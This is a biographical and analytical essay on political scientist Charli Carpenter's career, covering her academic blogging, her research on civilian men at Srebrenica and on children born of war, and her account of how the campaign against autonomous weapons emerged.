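# Charli Carpenter's career and her route to the study of autonomous weapons

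## Training, university posts and blogging

Charli Carpenter is a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She studies how standards of conduct in war arise, who campaigns for them, and which people and problems the campaigners leave out. Her subjects include the evacuation of civilians during the wars in the former Yugoslavia and weapons that select their own targets.

Carpenter's work relies on a few terms from international relations, which the campaign against anti-personnel landmines helps explain. Armies laid these mines routinely for most of the twentieth century. By the late 1990s most governments thought no army should, and about 160 states now belong to the 1997 treaty that bans them. This was a change in a *norm*, a shared standard of what a given kind of actor ought to do, whether or not it is written into law. A state can follow a norm without joining the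 treaty. The United States never joined the ban, but its forces hardly used such mines for about three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

A *norm entrepreneur* is a person or group that proposes a norm and tries to win others over to it. For example, in 1992 a handful of organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its coordinator, Jody Williams, spent the following years recruiting other groups and then governments. The campaign grew into a *transnational advocacy network*, meaning organisations and individuals in several countries who campaign together for a cause because they share a principle.

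The campaigners also asked governments to consider how mines affect the safety of people, which was an unfamiliar way to think about them. A general can defend a minefield as protection for a border, but it endangers the farmer who has to plough beside it, often for decades after the war. This approach is called *human security*, and it differs from traditional security studies, which focuses on the safety of states. UMass Amherst, in *Promoting Human Security Around the World*, credits the idea to Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the former United Nations secretary-general. Historians of the term more often begin with a 1994 UN Development Programme report, published while he was in office.

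Carpenter has spent much of her career asking why many harms in war, unlike landmines, have had neither individuals to launch a campaign against them nor a network to support one. On her UMass Amherst profile, she describes a particular interest in the "gap between intentions and outcomes among advocates of human security".

### Education and appointments

Carpenter earned her doctorate in political science at the University of Oregon. In 2001 she won the Jane Grant Dissertation Fellowship from Oregon's Center for the Study of Women in Society. According to the center's notice of *Innocent Women and Children*, the fellowship supported the research for that book, her first, which examines how ideas about gender affect the protection of civilians. The earliest entries on her list of articles are two from 2000, in *Human Rights Quarterly* and the *Journal of Genocide Research*.

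She taught at Drake University in Iowa and then at the University of Pittsburgh, where she was an assistant professor in the Graduate School of Public and International Affairs. From 2003 to 2005, the MacArthur Foundation and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded her work on children born of wartime rape. In August 2007, the NSF began funding a larger, three-year project to find out why human rights organisations take up some issues and pass over others. The project used interviews, focus groups, surveys and coding of advocacy websites. She started it at Pittsburgh and took it with her to UMass Amherst in 2008.

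Carpenter was still an assistant professor at UMass Amherst in 2010. The Mershon Center, a security research institute at Ohio State University, introduced her as an associate professor when she spoke there on 7 March 2014, and UMass was calling her a professor by the spring of 2022. Her UMass directory page, dated 2026, still lists her as Professor in the Department of Political Science.

Carpenter writes critically about advocacy, yet she has fairly wide connections outside the university. Good Good Good, a news outlet, lists fellowships at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, the Oakley Center and Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. According to *Charli Carpenter*, her contributor page at World Politics Review, she has also consulted for the United Nations, the State Department, the Department of Defense and human rights organisations. She has therefore advised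 several of the kinds of institution whose choices she studies, which gives her access to them and some stake in how they see themselves.

In 2020 Carpenter founded the Human Security Lab at UMass with Kevin Young, an economist who works on international political economy, and Bernhard Leidner, a social psychologist who studied violence between groups and who died in late 2022. She directs the Lab, which trains students and does research that aid agencies, governments and advocacy organisations can use. By June 2023, 19 undergraduates and 11 graduate students had worked there. The National Science Foundation, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and several UMass departments have supported it.

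The Lab's first large project began after American forces left Afghanistan in the summer of 2021, when it assembled a working group of more than 25 scholars of conflict to examine whether a peacekeeping mission could go in. They talked with Afghan intellectuals, aid organisations, think tanks and policymakers. No mission followed, but the discussions led to a USAID contract to study what the United States could do for women under the Taliban. The Lab used this research to produce an internal paper for the agency and a public briefing note. It then conducted large surveys of Afghans and, later, of American soldiers. ExpertFile's *Charli Carpenter*, a profile that UMass manages, still describes her as the Lab's director, with studies from 2025 among its recent work.

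### Duck of Minerva and Lawyers, Guns and Money

Long before the Lab, Carpenter was also reaching people outside her discipline through Duck of Minerva, a group blog on international relations that Dan Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, started in 2005. Duck of Minerva's *Why Blog Now?* (2023) lists Patrick Thaddeus Jackson and Rodger Payne as the other main early contributors. In a 2021 post on the blog, Nexon said he thought it was the first collective academic blog on the subject. He ran it more or less as an anarchy, in which any scholar of international relations could post. A single front page might hold a riff on logical empiricism, a polemic about graduate admissions and something about *Star Trek*.

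Carpenter joined the blog Duck of Minerva on 28 November 2007, while she was at Pittsburgh. *Resistance is futile* (2007) announced a "poorly defined, and perhaps indefinite, guest stint". She was still there two years later, when she introduced three guest bloggers in *New Year's Ducks* (2009) and reported that a fourth, Jon Western, was staying permanently. She went on to write many more posts, and one from August 2010 is now on page 38 of the blog's archive of her writing.

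In January 2010 she joined a second blog, Lawyers, Guns and Money, which is more partisan and more concerned with day-to-day politics. Robert Farley, one of its founders, knew her through academic circles, and Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Who are We?* describes her and Nexon as already "internet famous" when they joined. Carpenter (2010) explained in *Juggling Blog-spots* that she would divide her material by audience, with posts on foreign policy, popular culture and human security going to the new blog and posts on international relations theory staying at the Duck. A reader of the new blog promptly asked what "human security" meant, and whether it was security from aliens or from airport screeners. She added the comment to her post and wrote that this should be fun.

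In her posts, she reported from conferences, complained about her profession, advertised new articles and tried out arguments, including some early ones about autonomous weapons. Other posts were plainly for amusement, such as *Sunday Nerd Blogging* (2012). Popular culture was also part of her academic work. Her publications include a chapter with Hrvoje Cvijanovic on civil-military relations in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, and she lists the role of popular culture in human security policy among her research interests.

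### The article with Drezner

Carpenter wrote most fully about blogging in "International Relations 2.0: The Implications of New Media for an Old Profession", an article with Daniel Drezner, a political scientist and one of the first well-known bloggers in the field. *International Studies Perspectives* published it in August 2010. The title refers to "Web 2.0", then the name for sites whose users write the content, and the article concentrates on blogs and social networking sites.

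The abstract of *Web 2.0 and the IR Profession* (Carpenter, 2010) argued that the discipline had not taken stock of how Web 2.0 tools were changing it. It described change at three levels. The first was the daily work of scholars, who could now argue with each other and with the public within hours. The second was the subject matter, since the people and governments that scholars study had begun to use the same tools, and mainstream research had been slow to notice. The third, and the most ambitious, was the discipline's constitutive rules, which settle what counts as scholarship. Such a rule changes, for example, if scholars come to treat a blog exchange as a real contribution to a debate.

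The authors drew largely on their own experience, reflecting on how their roles had changed since the new media arrived. That suits an essay about professional identity, and both had seen the change firsthand. But blogging had gone well for both of them, so their experience cannot show what happened to scholars who blogged and found no readers, or who avoided blogging because an adviser told them to.

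The delay in publishing the article illustrated one of its own points. Carpenter remarked that the text was thirteen months old when it came out, and that with a shorter delay it would probably have discussed WikiLeaks, the site that publishes leaked documents, as a source of data for researchers. The discipline was also slow to catch up on the second level. In the spring of 2012, the organisers of a conference roundtable still wrote that there was little work in international relations on information flows and global politics; their abstract appears in Duck of Minerva's *Transnational Politics, i(I)r(R) and the Information Age* (2012).

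### Does a blog post count as scholarship?

Many of Carpenter's colleagues worried more immediately about tenure, the permanent post that a university grants or refuses after a trial period of some years. In October 2005 the University of Chicago refused it to Drezner, who had blogged there since 2002. His department denied that the blog had played any part, but *Slate* (2005) reported that junior academics with blogs were still badly frightened, because his record had looked so strong. Carpenter took the same risk, since she was untenured when she joined the Duck and for some time afterwards. Her later promotion shows that blogging did not prevent her from advancing, though one career is little evidence of the odds for others.

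The International Studies Association, the main professional body in the field, held a panel on these questions in February 2010. The speakers were Drezner, Carpenter, Farley, a graduate student from the University of North Carolina, and Stephen Walt and Joseph Nye, two of the discipline's most senior figures. *Delayed Live Blogging* (2010), IPE at UNC's notes from the panel, estimates that about a hundred people came. Nye liked the back-and-forth of blogs but worried that nobody edits posts or checks their facts, and that they are hard to cite seriously. Walt wanted universities to accept blogging without requiring it, and wanted bloggers to disclose their conflicts of interest. Farley thought that if blogging informs debate, untenured scholars should be free to do it too, though he wondered whether quarrelling with commenters was a good use of anyone's time.

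Carpenter had come across a blog on Somali piracy by an undergraduate on a study-abroad programme, and wondered whether the Duck should link to it. She asked whether readers should judge a blog by the quality of its posts or by the standing of its author. She was then more than two years into her study of why human rights organisations adopt some issues and not others, which dealt with a similar question, since in both cases somebody well placed decides whether to pass on the work of somebody who is not.

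Walt had called the blogosphere lawless, and Nye asked what its norms should be. Carpenter (2010) answered in *What Norms Should Guide Academic Bloggers?* that scholars who blog are brokers between the university and the public. They should show other academics that one can explain a complicated idea clearly, and even with some snark. They should also show the public how to argue from facts and respect people who disagree. Drezner doubted that one set of norms could fit blogs with such different aims, and feared that imposing one would keep newcomers out.

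Carpenter and her co-author Drezner also disagreed about whether satire could contribute to a scholarly debate. Carpenter had made a *Star Wars*-themed video mocking an online quarrel over whether academics had become useless to policymakers, which Nye had set off with a newspaper column and Drezner had joined. In Duck of Minerva's *The Transmogrification of Scholarly Discourse* (2010), she argued that the video made a serious point, that people were using blogs to lament a gulf between theory and policy when blogs were where that gulf was closing. Drezner was not persuaded, and Carpenter conceded that plenty of scholars had complimented her on the video but hardly anyone in the debate had taken up its argument. She had stronger evidence two years later, when an academic paper on the theory-policy divide cited blog comments, tweets and YouTube videos, including hers. In *Geeking Out on the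 Theory-Policy Divide*, Carpenter (2012) took this as a sign that some scholars now read such things as part of the discussion. She left it to future studies to say whether that was common, or a good thing.

Surveys from the same period suggest that opinion was moving her way. *Global International Relations Out of the Classroom Onto the Web* (Global Voices, 2012) reported that more than 28 per cent of scholars in the United States had cited a blog post in their research and more than 56 per cent used blogs in teaching. Ninety per cent thought that international relations blogs had a good effect on foreign policy making, but only a little over half thought they had a good effect on the discipline. These views of blogs' effects are scholars' own impressions, and the one about policy is flattering to them. *Blogging Identities on Israel/Palestine* (Sucharov and Sasley, 2013) noted growing support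 for counting blogs towards tenure, but shared Farley's concern that once departments start to grade blogs, they will impose the conditions that blogging had escaped. Sucharov and Sasley also reported that both of them had received threats over their public writing, and that in one case the federal authorities were called in.

The last real attempt to restrict academic blogging came in 2014, when the International Studies Association considered barring its journal editors from running their own blogs. The proposal failed. By Nexon's account, it was almost quaint by then, because Facebook and Twitter had been drawing away writers and readers for years, and the academic blogs that prospered had become edited outlets where scholars connected their research to the news. Carpenter and Drezner had described a profession that blogs were about to remake around the time independent blogs began to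 decline, though their broader claim has held up better than their example of blogs.

Carpenter's own public writing also moved to an edited outlet in about 2021, when she began a column for World Politics Review, a magazine on international affairs. In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she spent her spring break reporting for the magazine from the Polish border. She announced the trip on Twitter, and strangers sent her advice, requests for supplies and more than $8,600. UMass Amherst recounts in *UMass Political Scientist Charli Carpenter Assists Ukrainian Refugees During Spring Break* that she rented a nine-seat van, drove refugees and medical supplies, and paid for hotel rooms for seven families. She came back impressed by the volunteers but convinced that they could not replace governments and professional aid organisations, which still had little presence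 there.

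## Civilians whom protection efforts overlook

Most of the refugees who crossed into Poland in the spring of 2022 were women and children, because Ukraine had barred nearly all men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. Carpenter has written and commented extensively on the ban, according to her ExpertFile profile. The ban relates to the subject of her doctoral research. International law protects civilians of both sexes, but she noticed that the diplomats, journalists and aid workers who spoke up for civilians mostly referred to "women and children", and she wanted to know what this meant for civilian men.

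The law protecting civilians rests on *civilian immunity*, the norm that fighters must not attack people who take no direct part in the fighting. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires fighters to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Soldiers therefore have to judge people by what they are doing, but they often go by sex and age, which are easier to see. This makes a woman with a rifle look like a civilian and an unarmed 30-year-old man look like a combatant. Mistakes about men can affect many people, since only about a fifth of draft-age men worldwide serve in any armed force, by one estimate that Carpenter cites.

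The political scientist Adam Jones had been writing about the killing of men in the former Yugoslavia since 1994. Carpenter credits him with the insight that led to her 2003 article on the subject, *Women and Children First*, in its acknowledgements. She built on his insight by asking about the organisations that were trying to help.

### The evacuation of Srebrenica

Carpenter (2003) noted in *Women and Children First*, published in *International Organization*, that enemy forces in the Yugoslav wars were more likely to massacre adult men than any other noncombatants. Yet the international agencies responsible for protecting civilians evacuated women and children from besieged areas and left men of military age behind.

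Her main case was Srebrenica, a Muslim town in eastern Bosnia that Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded. In the spring of 1993 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, evacuated several thousand women, children, and elderly and sick people by truck. Philippe Morillon, the French general who commanded UN troops in Bosnia, had told the UNHCR official in charge to take no men under sixty. People were desperate to get on, and Time's *Flight of Terror* reported that five small children and two women were crushed to death during one eight-hour journey. The Security Council declared the town a safe area on 16 April 1993, but Bosnian Serb forces captured it in July 1995. They put the women and small children on buses and, as Stobbaerts recounts in *Srebrenica, thirty years later*, killed more than 8,000 men and boys within days.

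One explanation for why men were left out of the evacuation is that the besiegers controlled the roads and would not let them through, whatever aid workers believed. According to a 1993 account from the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the Serbs regarded all men aged 16 to 60 as potential war criminals. If this explanation is right, UNHCR could evacuate either the women and children or nobody, and refusing to evacuate them would have left them under shellfire without helping the men.

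Carpenter accepted that the agencies had to bargain for access, but she thought gender also mattered. Beliefs about who is vulnerable shaped how the agencies talked about protection, and therefore what they thought to ask for. Besiegers held similar beliefs, which limited what the agencies could get, because those who assumed that every man was a fighter would not release any men. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both a refusal to release men and an agency's failure to ask count as support for it. A besieging army also has a military reason to hold men who might rejoin the enemy, whatever it believes about gender. The town's defenders needed those men too, and the Bosnian government opposed the evacuations altogether because evacuating people helped the besiegers empty the territory.

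To tell whether men were left behind because of the agencies' beliefs or the besiegers' terms, we would want a case in which an agency could have evacuated men but did not try. The MSF account describes nearly the opposite. Morillon promised to stay in Srebrenica until all the wounded, including men, could leave, so at least one senior officer thought the terms were negotiable. But wounded men could not fight, so we can infer little from his promise about how the Serbs would have answered a request to evacuate healthy men.

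Carpenter drew partly on interviews with officials at UNHCR and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and concluded that UNHCR had overlooked the extreme danger to men when it bargained. That danger was known by 1993, since Serb forces had taken more than 200 people, nearly all men, from the hospital at Vukovar in Croatia in 1991 and killed them. The interviews are good evidence of how officials thought about such men, but much weaker evidence of what the besiegers would have conceded. She makes a good case that the agencies relied on a method that could reach only the people the besiegers would release, and kept describing those people as the vulnerable ones. It is much less clear that any men would have got out of Srebrenica if officials had held different beliefs.

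### Why advocates kept the phrase

In *Women, Children and Other Vulnerable Groups*, Carpenter (2005) examined how officials drafting statements in New York and Geneva described civilians. Unlike aid workers in Bosnia, who had to deal with besiegers, these officials could choose their words. She took documents from the website of OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, and the minutes of Security Council debates from 1999 to 2003, and coded each passage that mentioned women, men, girls or boys. The texts referred to women 151 times and to men 8 times. They used "women and children" to mean civilians 44 times, and specifically mentioned men as civilians 3 times. They described women as "vulnerable" 56 times and men once. OCHA's glossary listed women, children, the sick, the elderly and refugees as examples of civilians, but left out healthy men.

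Between May and October 2002, Carpenter also interviewed officials at OCHA, UNHCR and the ICRC, among others. Many knew that the phrase was misleading but had practical reasons for keeping it. Armed groups are more willing to let in aid for people they do not see as fighters, so talking about women and children helped agencies look neutral. Journalists wanted a simple story, which an official at UNICEF, the UN children's agency, summed up as bad men with guns and innocent women and children who suffer. Agencies also had to persuade donors. When Carpenter asked at an ICRC seminar about presenting civilian men as a vulnerable group, one person answered, "If you suggest a program for 'vulnerable men' no one will fund it."

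The other audience was women's organisations, which had fought for years to get human rights groups to take violence against women seriously. Aid agencies relied on them for expertise and support. An official in UNHCR's gender unit admitted that the agency's language was a bit outdated, but feared that "as soon as you stop talking about women, women are forgotten". Carpenter criticised agencies whose mandate covered all civilians but who had borrowed their language from a campaign for women. She did not think women's organisations were responsible for speaking for men.

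The agencies were also careless with numbers. Their publicity often said that 80 per cent of refugees were women and children, which a UNHCR statistician thought pointless, since women and everyone under 18 make up most of any population. Another popular claim was that the civilian share of war casualties had risen from under 5 per cent to 90 per cent in a century, and that most of these civilians were women and children. Carpenter traced the citations back and found that the recent figure included deaths from indirect and long-term causes, which the older figures usually left out. A trainer at another ICRC seminar told her the source of the numbers wasn't important.

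Carpenter worried that armed groups would learn the rule as advocates taught it. The Bosnian Serb Army often let women and children flee while it killed the men, and then claimed to have respected civilian immunity. The phrase "women and children" gave the army an excuse that foreign audiences might partly accept, though UN publicity probably did not give it the idea, since it had its own reasons for killing men. Carpenter acknowledged that the 2005 article had not systematically tested whether such language changes what agencies do in the field. An ICRC official assured her that it does not, and that the organisation helps civilian men without publicising it. She doubted this, partly because an official at the US government's disaster relief office could not name any programme aimed at civilian men.

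There was also little research at the time on whether the public cares less about men. Anne-Kathrin Kreft and Mattias Agerberg have since tested this in three survey experiments with American respondents, which Sabeti summarised for the American Political Science Association in 2023. In the first, people guessed that men made up 57 per cent of the civilians killed in Syria. The figure in the conflict data is 88.6 per cent, and respondents who learned this became less inclined to see the victims as innocent and more hesitant about aid and admitting refugees. In the second, people read about an invented civil war and were less sympathetic when most of the victims were men. In the third, they chose between groups of refugees and were 33 per cent less likely to prefer an all-male group to one with no men.

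So the advocates had judged their audience correctly, at least with Americans. The Syrian result is also a problem for Carpenter, who wanted agencies to be more accurate, because an agency that publishes the true share of men among the dead may raise less money for everyone, including men.

### The book and its critics

*Innocent Women and Children* (2006) brought this research together and extended it to governments and armed groups. Carpenter distinguished two effects of beliefs about gender. A *regulative* effect changes what people do, as when an official keeps a man off a truck. A *constitutive* effect changes the categories they think in, so that they do not count the man as vulnerable. Other scholars of norms tended to ask whether a norm was strong or weak. Carpenter argued to them that a written rule can also spread an unwritten one that contradicts it. Even as diplomats voice stronger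 support for civilian immunity, they may be spreading the idea that it does not cover men.

Inger Skjelsbæk, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reviewed the book warmly in 2007. She wrote that feminist scholars, herself included, often claim to study both sexes but frequently fail to, and that she had not seen male vulnerability brought forward in this way before. Erin Baines of the University of British Columbia began her review the same year by recalling that when she learned about the First World War in sixth grade, she secretly congratulated herself on being a girl because the boys would have to fight.

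The more serious objections came from other scholars of gender and war. Sjoberg and Peet (2011), in *A(nother) Dark Side of the Protection Racket*, agreed that ideas about gender are built into civilian immunity, but thought these ideas also help explain why armies attack civilians on purpose. If a country says it is fighting to protect its women and children, its enemy can strike at the reason for fighting by attacking them. On this view, the phrase "women and children" endangers women too, whereas Carpenter had mostly described it as protecting them while leaving men less protected. Both effects could be real, even in the same war. Bosnian Serb forces killed men at Srebrenica, and elsewhere in Bosnia they raped women on a large scale.

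Helen Kinsella, a political theorist whose work Carpenter draws on, traces the distinction between civilian and combatant to the Enlightenment and finds that ideas about men and women helped create it. If she is right, there may never have been a neutral norm for the phrase "women and children" to distort. Carpenter can reasonably answer that the 1977 text defines a civilian without mentioning sex, and that advocates can hold armies to that definition whatever its origins. Kinsella's history still helps explain why the habit is so hard to break. A later review by ODI, a London think tank, found that humanitarian agencies still took "gender" to mean women and grouped women with children.

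### Children born of war

Before she studied the men of Srebrenica, Carpenter had written about another neglected group, the children of women raped during the Bosnian war. She wrote the paper as a first-year student at Oregon, and *Human Rights Quarterly* published it in 2000. Lawyers and activists were arguing that forced impregnation could be a form of genocide, since some of the rapists had told women that they would bear Serb babies. Carpenter objected that this argument treated the children as weapons or as evidence, and that hardly anyone was asking what they needed. She was advised against such a risky dissertation topic and wrote about gender and the protection of civilians instead. By 2004 she was doing fieldwork on the children in Bosnia.

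The usual term is now *children born of war*. It covers children conceived through wartime rape or sexual exploitation, as well as those fathered by enemy soldiers, occupiers or peacekeepers. Nobody knows how many there are. Norway's War and Children Identity Project put the number alive in 2005 at 500,000, but Carpenter thought such figures unreliable because no one had collected data systematically, mothers often hide what happened to avoid stigma, and governments sometimes inflate the numbers for propaganda. She added that whether there were a hundred such children or half a million should not matter, because each has a right to protection. Each child's right doesn't depend on the total, but an agency with a limited budget needs to know roughly how many children it would be helping.

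In 2005 her team at Pittsburgh held four focus groups with staff from major humanitarian organisations to find out whether existing programmes were reaching these children. According to *Pitt Professor*, a University of Pittsburgh news release from that November, the aid workers readily described how communities shun the children, some caretakers neglect or abandon them, and some of the children are killed as infants. But almost none could name a programme that addressed these problems, or show that general programmes for children were dealing with them. They mostly said they did not have enough data to know.

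Many of them also doubted that they should do anything special for the children. They feared that attention would deepen the stigma or cause resentment among others who had suffered in the war, and they knew of programmes that had put rape survivors in greater danger by identifying them. They seemed unanimous that the children should not have their own orphanages. Carpenter respected these concerns in her recommendations. For example, she suggested better postnatal care for all new mothers in emergencies, which would help these children without singling them out. She presented the report to UNICEF's child protection unit on 23 November.

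Carpenter's edited collection *Born of War* (2007) brought together case studies from several conflicts and found that communities treat children born of war in very different ways. A review in the journal *Atlantis* identified conflicts between the rights and needs of mothers and those of their children as the hardest issue in the book. For instance, a mother may want nobody to know how her child was conceived, while the child may want to know who the father was.

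Carpenter explained this neglect in *Forgetting Children Born of War* (2010). She argues that human rights groups decide who has a claim by first deciding what wrong took place and who is to blame. In Bosnia the wrong was the rape of women by enemy soldiers, often as part of an attack on their whole people. This gave the women and their nation a claim, but not the children born of the rapes, because they were a result of the crime. The people who later harmed the children were often relatives or neighbours, and sometimes the mothers, all of whom counted as victims in this account. A campaign for the children would have had to accuse them, which would have complicated the case against the rapists.

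Blattman (2012), a political scientist then at Yale who had worked on child soldiers, praised the book for getting beyond sensation to facts, though he also thanked Carpenter for commenting on drafts of his review.

The aid workers had given a different reason for the silence, which was that it protected the children. This is a reasonable concern. A former child soldier generally knows what he did, but a child born of rape may not know about it until an aid programme makes contact. Still, if agencies had been helping quietly, some of the people in the focus groups should have been able to say how, and almost none could. Stigma had not stopped the same organisations from working openly for child soldiers and for children orphaned by AIDS. The fear of doing harm is a good reason not to identify a particular child, but a much weaker one for not collecting anonymous data or for leaving the whole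 group out of plans and policies. Carpenter's explanation fits those omissions better, though the focus groups took place a decade after the Bosnian war and cannot establish what the organisations were thinking during it.

Her earlier research made the neglect more puzzling. The officials she interviewed in 2002 had told her that the public responds to helpless and innocent victims, a description that fits newborn babies better than anyone. Yet child soldiers, some of whom had killed people, had an international coalition campaigning for them, while children born of war had none. Carpenter was already studying this contrast in a 2005 paper, which the bibliography *Children Born of War* (2020) lists under the subtitle "Issue Emergence and Non-Emergence Around Children and Armed Conflict". If neither innocence nor severe harm was enough to get a group noticed, something else had to explain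 why advocates take up some causes and pass over others.

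## How autonomous weapons became her case study of neglected causes

Carpenter's work on children born of war had left her asking why advocates take up some causes and neglect others. She concluded that a few well-connected organisations choose causes on behalf of all the others, a power she calls *agenda-vetting*. A *norm entrepreneur*, the person who first raises a cause, takes it to one of these organisations, whose staff have limited time and money and many competing requests. A cause they turn down rarely gets far, however persistent the entrepreneur. If they formally take it up, a step known as *issue adoption*, other organisations follow, because the cause now has a backer that governments listen to.

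The political scientist Clifford Bob had already called such organisations gatekeepers. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen summarise his account in *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (2019), a small group shapes what everyone else works on because it has most of the staff, funding, political access and credibility. Carpenter thought the power came from an organisation's position in the network. If two groups have equal budgets but most of the others look to only one of them, that one can determine whether a cause succeeds or fails. Researchers can estimate such positions by counting the links between organisations' websites.

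Position also affects what the gatekeepers choose. In a 2013 preview of her next book on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that their staff consider a cause's links to other causes and its effect on their relations with other organisations, as well as its merits. A study she published with three colleagues in 2014 gives this some support. Carpenter reported that relations within the network were among the considerations practitioners raised most consistently when they judged particular causes. However, the reasons practitioners give may not be their actual reasons.

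### Four weapons

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) illustrated the theory by comparing four weapons. Governments had agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But leading advocates were not seriously considering a ban on depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells, or on *fully autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Campaigners now call these autonomous weapons "killer robots".

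These four cases count against the obvious explanation that advocates respond to the worst suffering. Landmines had maimed people for decades, but the laser ban came before armies regularly used blinding lasers. Armies had fired depleted uranium in several wars, whereas fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and neither had a major campaign against it. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had opposed both of the banned weapons. Carpenter later wrote that the presence or absence of these two organisations explains more than any other single factor why some weapons campaigns become prominent.

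Four cases cannot show that the two organisations made the difference, since the organisations may be good at picking causes that would have succeeded anyway. Scientists also dispute how much depleted uranium harms health, which gives organisations a reason to avoid the subject that has little to do with networks. And the gatekeepers did not always act first. According to Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Sweden and Switzerland decided in 1986 to pursue a ban on blinding lasers, three years before the ICRC took up the issue. The ICRC endorsed a landmine ban only in February 1994, more than a year after the campaign began.

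Carpenter announced the article in a blog post, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks in Battle* (2011), and called the article a "short early version" of a larger project. The article quickly became dated, because within two years there was a campaign against one of the weapons she had described as neglected.

### From science fiction to a campaign

Academics had been calling for limits on autonomous weapons since 2004. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began pressing governments for an international code of conduct in 2007, the year Carpenter started following the issue. In 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They sought help, without success, from organisations in *humanitarian disarmament*, the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. When Carpenter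 asked people in those organisations that year about the idea of limits, many were bemused, because they had more serious threats to deal with and nobody had built these weapons. One told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." In the spring of 2011 no advocacy organisation had the issue formally on its agenda.

That September, Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the ICRC, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech on new technologies and the laws of war. In early 2012, Article 36, a small British organisation founded the year before, became the first advocacy group to call for a ban. Human Rights Watch made the same call on 19 November 2012 in *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic.

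Carpenter posted about the report on Duck of Minerva the same day and called it a watershed. She wrote that Human Rights Watch would give a fringe issue credibility, and that a full report showed more commitment than a press release or an item on a website. The report separated autonomous weapons from drones, which a person flies remotely, and focused on the protection of civilians, the argument most likely to interest military lawyers. She predicted that killer robots would move to the centre of the humanitarian disarmament agenda.

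Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of the new Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign began in London in April 2013, and 29 organisations had signed up by mid-May. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

Scholars of advocacy usually start with a campaign that succeeded and work backwards. Carpenter had followed this one for five years while it was still a failure, and she made her prediction before she knew how other organisations would respond. This makes the case better evidence than the four-weapon comparison. The test is still imperfect, because Human Rights Watch and six other organisations had agreed to form a coalition before the report came out, and some of the apparent followers had helped to plan the campaign.

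### Why did Human Rights Watch join?

The theory is much less useful for explaining why a gatekeeper later accepts a cause it has refused. Carpenter gives an important part to Kellenberger's speech, as a signal from one gatekeeper that others could take the issue seriously. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen went back to the speech and found little urgency in it. Kellenberger said that whether such weapons could obey the law would depend on their sensors and programming, and asked his audience to consider that the weapons might harm fewer civilians. He also discussed cyberwarfare and drones, and neither set off a comparable campaign among these organisations, which suggests that a mention by the ICRC's president was not enough to start one.

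Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think Human Rights Watch was competing for control of the issue. Organisations that join a campaign early get to decide what it asks for and who speaks for it, so once Article 36 had called for a ban, waiting became risky. The two also stress the role of campaigners who move between organisations and want to keep using what they know. Seven of the eight groups on the first steering committee, or their leaders, had worked on landmines. A ban suited their experience better than detailed regulation, which would have given the roboticists more influence.

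Their own evidence on timing is mixed, and competition with Article 36 explains the demand for a ban better than the decision to get involved. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, told them that autonomous weapons first appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011, a month after Kellenberger's speech. Article 36 did not make its call until about five months later, so competition with it cannot explain the initial interest. Wareham added that colleagues passed the memo around for about a year without much urgency. If so, Article 36's call did not cause much of a rush to act either.

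A reader of the 2013 preview had suggested two simpler explanations: drone strikes had recently made the public more aware of robotic warfare, and the end of the campaign against cluster munitions had freed experienced people to work on something new. Carpenter replied that she had found many such factors at work and did not claim that networks always outweigh them. But she said that drones have human operators and raise different issues, and that the important factors were how people connected drones with autonomous weapons and which groups of advocates worked on each. Her correction about drones is fair, but her reply makes the theory very flexible, since one can redescribe almost any fact about a cause as a fact about its relation to other causes.

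She did not directly answer the point about free time, which is well supported. Richard Moyes, later a founder of Article 36, had said in March 2008 that he wanted to campaign against autonomous weapons once the work on cluster munitions was over, though his employer at the time showed little interest. The cluster munitions treaty came into force in August 2010. This timing helps explain why campaigners were looking for a new subject around 2011, but not why they chose autonomous weapons over depleted uranium.

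Article 36 was too small and new to be a gatekeeper in Bob's sense, but its founders knew people in several separate weapons campaigns. In *Networks in Arms*, Carpenter expected these connections to give the group unusual influence and perhaps let it start campaigns on neglected weapons. Her general claim about connections therefore holds up better than her narrower claim about Human Rights Watch and the ICRC.

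*'Lost' Causes*, the book that came out of the project, was published in 2014. It covers the robot campaign alongside two other attempts to win over gatekeepers, one for compensating civilians harmed in lawful attacks and the other for banning the circumcision of infant boys. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, a World Politics Review article presenting the book, Carpenter asked why campaigners had chosen weapons that did not exist when the public was already worried about drones.

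### An observer who took a side

For much of this time Carpenter would not say whether she favoured a ban. In August 2012 she spent a week at the Chautauqua Institution in New York State with lawyers, philosophers and engineers who were debating military robotics. Some people in the debate wanted a ban and some wanted regulation, while the roboticist Ronald Arkin thought the weapons could make war more humane. Carpenter explained in Duck of Minerva's *Field Reports* (2012) that until her case study was finished she would ask questions, play devil's advocate, clarify the law and report on all sides, but not recommend a policy.

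The rule protected her access to people who disagreed and made her account of them easier to trust, but it could not stop her from affecting the neglect she was studying. She drew some attention to the cause when she questioned busy officials who had ignored it and then wrote about it on a widely read blog.

Her restraint was evident that November, when a reader named Mark objected to the argument of *Losing Humanity*. He pointed out that the laws of war forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but do not require armies to minimize civilian deaths. If a robot could one day tell a frightened civilian from an attacker as well as a soldier can, the case for a ban would become a dispute about software. Mark thought the better reasons for a ban were that robots make war more likely and that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's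 decision.

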